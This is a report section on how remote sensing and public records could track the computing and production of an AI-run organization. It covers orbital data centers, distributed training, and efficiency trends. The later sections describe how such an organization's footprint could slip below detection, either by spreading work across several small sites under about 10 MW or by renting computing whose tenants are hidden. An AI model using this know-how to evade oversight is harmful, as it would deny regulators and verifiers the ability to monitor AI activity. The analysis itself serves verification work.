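An organization that uses contractors may have no factory or warehouse of its own to observe. It can design a product, pay a second firm to make it and a third to store and deliver it. Xiaomi did this for years. Changping is the first factory it fully owns, and its 10 million phones a year would be only about 6% of the roughly 170 million that Xiaomi shipped in 2024. Even perfect monitoring of Changping would therefore miss most of the company's production. Several brands may share a contractor's plant,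 and its heat and lorry traffic show only their combined activity. The same problem arises at Amazon's warehouses, which hold stock for thousands of independent sellers.

Products can help identify the company. European Union rules require most consumer goods to carry the name and address of the manufacturer. A firm that has someone else make a product and sells it under its own brand legally counts as the manufacturer. In the United States, a phone needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which publishes the applicant's name and often photographs of the phone's interior. Anyone can look up who is responsible for a phone, but not how many the company has made or in which factory.

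## Computing in orbit and across many small sites

Nearly all computing takes place in buildings on land, and computing for the largest AI systems is concentrated at a few very big sites. This could change, because several companies plan to put servers in orbit and AI developers have learned to train and run models across distant data centers. How much of an AI-run organization's computing is visible also depends on whether chips and software become more efficient faster than the organization finds new work for them.

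### What has flown and what is planned

An orbital data center is a satellite that runs servers on solar power and sends the results to Earth. In a suitable orbit, it gets sunlight almost all the time, and nobody lives nearby to object to it. Heatmap News' *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026) reports that 71% of poll respondents would oppose a data center near their home.

So far only small experiments have flown. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and Zhejiang Laboratory launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body constellation, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*. Laser links let the satellites work together on one task. The satellites also photograph the Earth, which gives their owners another source of income while demand for orbital computing is uncertain.

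The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The Next Web credits the company with being the first to train a language model in orbit, but China in Space points out that an ADA Space satellite had trained one in September 2024. The amount of computing was tiny, since one H100 is rated at 700 watts, less than an electric kettle.

| Project | In orbit | Planned |
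|---|---|---|
| Three-Body (China) | 12 satellites by February 2026 | 2,800 satellites |
| Starcloud (United States) | One satellite with an H100 | A 200 kW satellite, originally due in October 2026 |
| Suncatcher (Google) | None | Two prototypes in 2027 |
| Beijing Astro-Future Institute (China) | None by February 2026 | A demonstration satellite, then 16 large spacecraft |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | None known | Up to 1 million satellites |

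SpaceX's plan is by far the largest. The company applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2026 and received a licence on 25 November. It must have one satellite in place by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the whole constellation. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) points out that the company did not have to post a bond. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application. The FCC also accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 km, but the company wants nearly all the satellites above that height. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the order does not establish that any Starmind satellite is operating.

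### Getting rid of 150 kilowatts

In June 2026 SpaceX published its first design, AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* lists a wingspan of 70 metres and a computing load of 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. That is roughly the load of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so all of it has to leave as radiation. A flat panel that radiates from both sides needs an area of

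area = heat ÷ (2 × emissivity × σ × T⁴).

Here T is the panel's absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and emissivity compares the surface with a perfect emitter. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side gives off about 413 watts per square metre. The panel therefore needs

150,000 W ÷ (2 × 413 W/m²) ≈ 180 m².

AI1's radiator is smaller, at 110 square metres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026). A panel of that size could shed the peak load of 150 kW at about 67 °C, or the average load of 120 kW at about 48 °C. These temperatures are feasible, since processors often run at 80 °C or more, but they leave much less margin than a panel at 27 °C. If the 110 square metres counted both faces of a smaller panel, it would have to run at about 130 °C at peak load, which is too hot. These estimates ignore sunlight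 and the Earth's infrared radiation, both of which warm the panel.

One gigawatt would take

1,000,000 kW ÷ 150 kW ≈ 6,700 satellites,

or about 8,300 at the average load. SpaceX's stated goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. With AI1 that would mean about 670,000 satellites annually, and the company would use up its licence for a million in 18 months.

### What observers on the ground could learn

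Large computing satellites would be easy to find. SpaceX intends to use orbits that roughly follow the line between day and night, so people below would often see the satellites in sunlight against a darkening sky. The American Astronomical Society opposes the licence partly because of this visibility. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

A telescope could also estimate a satellite's power. The atmosphere blurs a telescope's view to about one arcsecond, or 3 metres at a distance of 600 km. AI1's wingspan is more than 20 times that, so its solar panels would show up as a distinct shape. Quartz (2026) puts their output at 250 watts per square metre, which means

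150,000 W ÷ 250 W/m² = 600 m² of panels.

An observer could calculate the most power a satellite can use continuously from the area of its solar panels. This limit is firmer than one based on a data center's substation because the satellite has no other power source.

In principle, an infrared telescope could also show whether a satellite's servers are working. The satellite's radiator emits nearly all of the servers' heat, unlike a data center's roof, and would cool if the servers stopped. Clouds would still block the view at times, and an observer could watch a satellite in low orbit for only minutes per pass.

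Orbital tracking adds a count of the satellites and a history of their movements. The US Space Force tracks objects larger than about 10 centimetres and publishes most of their orbits, along with the launch each came from. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that new FCC rules also require operators to share tracking data. Under a United Nations convention, governments register the satellites they launch, but they only have to describe each satellite's function in general terms.

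The spacing of satellites' orbits may indicate what kind of computing they do. Google's 2025 design study for Suncatcher describes 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of the centre of their cluster, close enough for laser links at data-centre speeds. Such a formation would suggest that the satellites share large tasks, such as training a model. Widely spaced satellites would be better suited to answering separate requests.

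Launch records help check a company's claimed capacity. SpaceX gives AI1's power as 70 kW per ton, so a satellite with a 150 kW peak should weigh about 2.1 tonnes. A rocket that can lift 100 tonnes could carry at most 46 of them, so a company that claimed to have added a gigawatt after ten such launches would be exaggerating.

Radio licences identify the operator and its intended orbits. The FCC (2026) published SpaceX's application for comment, which put objections from competitors and astronomers on the public record. But the licensed frequencies are only for backup and emergency control. The main connection is by laser, and the narrow beams are hard to intercept. The lasers send results to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which also carry ordinary internet traffic.

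These records don't show who the customer is or what work the satellite does. A satellite that trains a model for one company may have the same orbit and panels as one that processes queries from another company's customers. The owner of an orbital data center is easier to identify than the owners of many buildings, but the tenants are just as hard to identify. An AI-run shop could have its model calls processed in orbit without being told.

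Orbital computing would also leave new traces on the ground. SpaceX plans to make the satellites at a factory in Bastrop, Texas, where it has more than 1,000 acres (400 hectares) and expects to start production by the end of 2027, according to Tesla North (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) reports that the June presentation also covered Terafab, a chip factory planned with Tesla.

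### Launches, repairs and cost

The number of launches is the clearest obstacle. SpaceX says that its goal requires thousands a year, while Canales counts about 145 a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the large rocket the plan depends on. Starship had reached orbit only twice by the end of November 2026. If each of the 145 carried 100 tonnes, they could add

145 × 100 tonnes × 70 kW per tonne ≈ 1 GW a year,

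about the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. At the same payload, 100 gigawatts would take about 14,000 launches.

The price of each launch matters just as much. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching 1,000 processors on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would cost about $74,000 per processor, roughly twice the price of an H100. At Starship's target of $100 a kilogram, the cost would fall to about $1,600. That figure assumes each processor accounts for only 16 kilograms, excluding solar panels and radiators. A complete AI1 weighs about 30 kilograms for each of its 72 processors, which raises the cost to roughly $3,000. This would still be a small part of the total if SpaceX meets its target.

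In the four cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as computing on the ground. China in Space quotes $51 billion for a gigawatt in orbit and $16 billion on Earth. The $16 billion figure is less than half of the $38 billion that Epoch AI uses, so it probably leaves out the chips. Adding $26 billion for servers and networks to both figures would give $77 billion in orbit and $42 billion on Earth, a ratio of 1.8.

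Servers in orbit would also be harder to repair than servers on the ground. A faulty satellite would usually stay faulty, and the chips in all the satellites would become outdated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has cited launch costs and the replacement of broken equipment as objections. SpaceX itself warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to a Reuters report quoted by Gizmodo.

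Supporters can reply that launch prices have fallen before and that power on Earth is getting harder to obtain. Scientific American notes that SpaceX made reusable boosters routine, which lends some credibility to the company's plans for Starship. A few hundred satellites by the early 2030s seem plausible. For now, orbit holds a negligible share of the world's AI computing.

### Training and running models across sites

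Spreading computing across sites on the ground is much further along. Running a model this way is easy because each request is separate and involves little data. A provider can keep complete copies of the model in several data centers and send each request to one with spare capacity. Sending a request 1,000 km further through optical fibre and returning the answer adds about 10 milliseconds, which a user waiting several seconds would not notice.

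The delay matters more if a provider splits one copy of a model between distant sites, because data has to travel between them for every token. A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds for each one, so adding 10 milliseconds per token cuts its speed to about 33 a second. Providers therefore have good reason to keep each copy in one place.

Training is harder to spread out. Groups of chips work on different batches of text, and each calculates adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the usual method, all the groups average their adjustments before taking the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes

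200 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 16 seconds.

If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips spend about 60% of their time waiting. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, reduces the wait by letting each group take hundreds of steps before averaging. With an exchange every 500 steps, waiting would fall to about 0.3% of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each step.

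In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were spread over three continents. In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Most of that work is generating attempts at problems, which separate sites can do without constant communication.

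Large developers also use several sites, but mostly very big ones. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. That November, Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network connecting its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta. These buildings are among the easiest in the world to find in satellite images, and linking them does not hide them.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest projects training models over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models, but that their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years, but growth that fast from a small base seldom lasts.

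*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that large training runs will probably stay in a few big data centers unless governments restrict them. Scher and Thiergart still consider tracking chips more promising than tracking buildings, partly because clusters of around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. In Nvidia's H100 servers, 5,000 chips need about 6 MW, less than the level at which satellites reliably detect a data center.

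### Efficiency against growth

The largest sites are still growing quickly. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity is growing faster than power because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Dividing one yearly rate by the other gives the improvement:

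3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year.

Software is improving too. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (uncertainty range 5 to 14 months). Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so an organization that trains small models may have benefited less.

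| Trend | Doubling or halving time | Factor per year | Effect on footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest data center | 10 months | 2.3 | Grows |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 7 months | 3.3 | Grows, but more slowly than capacity |
| Computing per watt, from the two rows above | About 2 years | 1.4 | Shrinks for a fixed task |
| Training computing for a given ability, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 | Shrinks for a fixed ability |

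Suppose that an organization needs 10 MW for a workload that never changes, and that efficiency improves 1.6 times a year. After five years it needs

10 MW ÷ 1.6⁵ = 10 MW ÷ 10.5 ≈ 1 MW.

The organization would do the same work, but its data center would have gone from conspicuous to about as noticeable as a hospital's cooling plant. The assumed rate is realistic, since Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Omaha buildings imply an improvement of roughly 1.7 times a year from newer chips alone.

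The result changes if the workload grows:

power after n years = 10 MW × (workload growth ÷ efficiency growth)ⁿ.

| Workload growth per year | Power after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 MW |
| 1.3 times | 3.5 MW |
| 1.6 times | 10 MW |
| 2 times | 31 MW |
| 3 times | 232 MW |

The footprint grows when the workload grows faster than efficiency, which here means by more than 60% a year. At the record-breaking data centers, computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year while computing per watt improves by a factor of only 1.4, so their footprint grows.

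Whether remote sensing can detect an AI-run organization depends partly on what the organization does. A firm that processes a city's payroll has a fairly stable amount of work, so its footprint could become too small to detect. But cheaper computing might also lead the firm to switch to a larger model or have several agents check every payment, which could increase its electricity use even without new customers. If the firm moved into physical work, its robots would leave traces of their own.

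The number of sites also matters. A workload that doubles every year would need 31 MW after five years in the example above. If the organization went from one site to three over the same period, each would still need only about 10 MW. Its total footprint would have tripled without any single building looking bigger.

The amount of computing that fits below the 10 MW detection limit is also increasing. A 10 MW site with the same computing power per megawatt as Google's third Omaha building, about 1,400 H100-equivalents, would hold 14,000. If computing power per megawatt keeps growing 1.6 times a year, a site of that size could hold nearly 150,000 in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less publicity, so they leave less written evidence. Chip tracking is less affected by small sites because a manufacturer can record every processor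 it makes, however few end up in one building.
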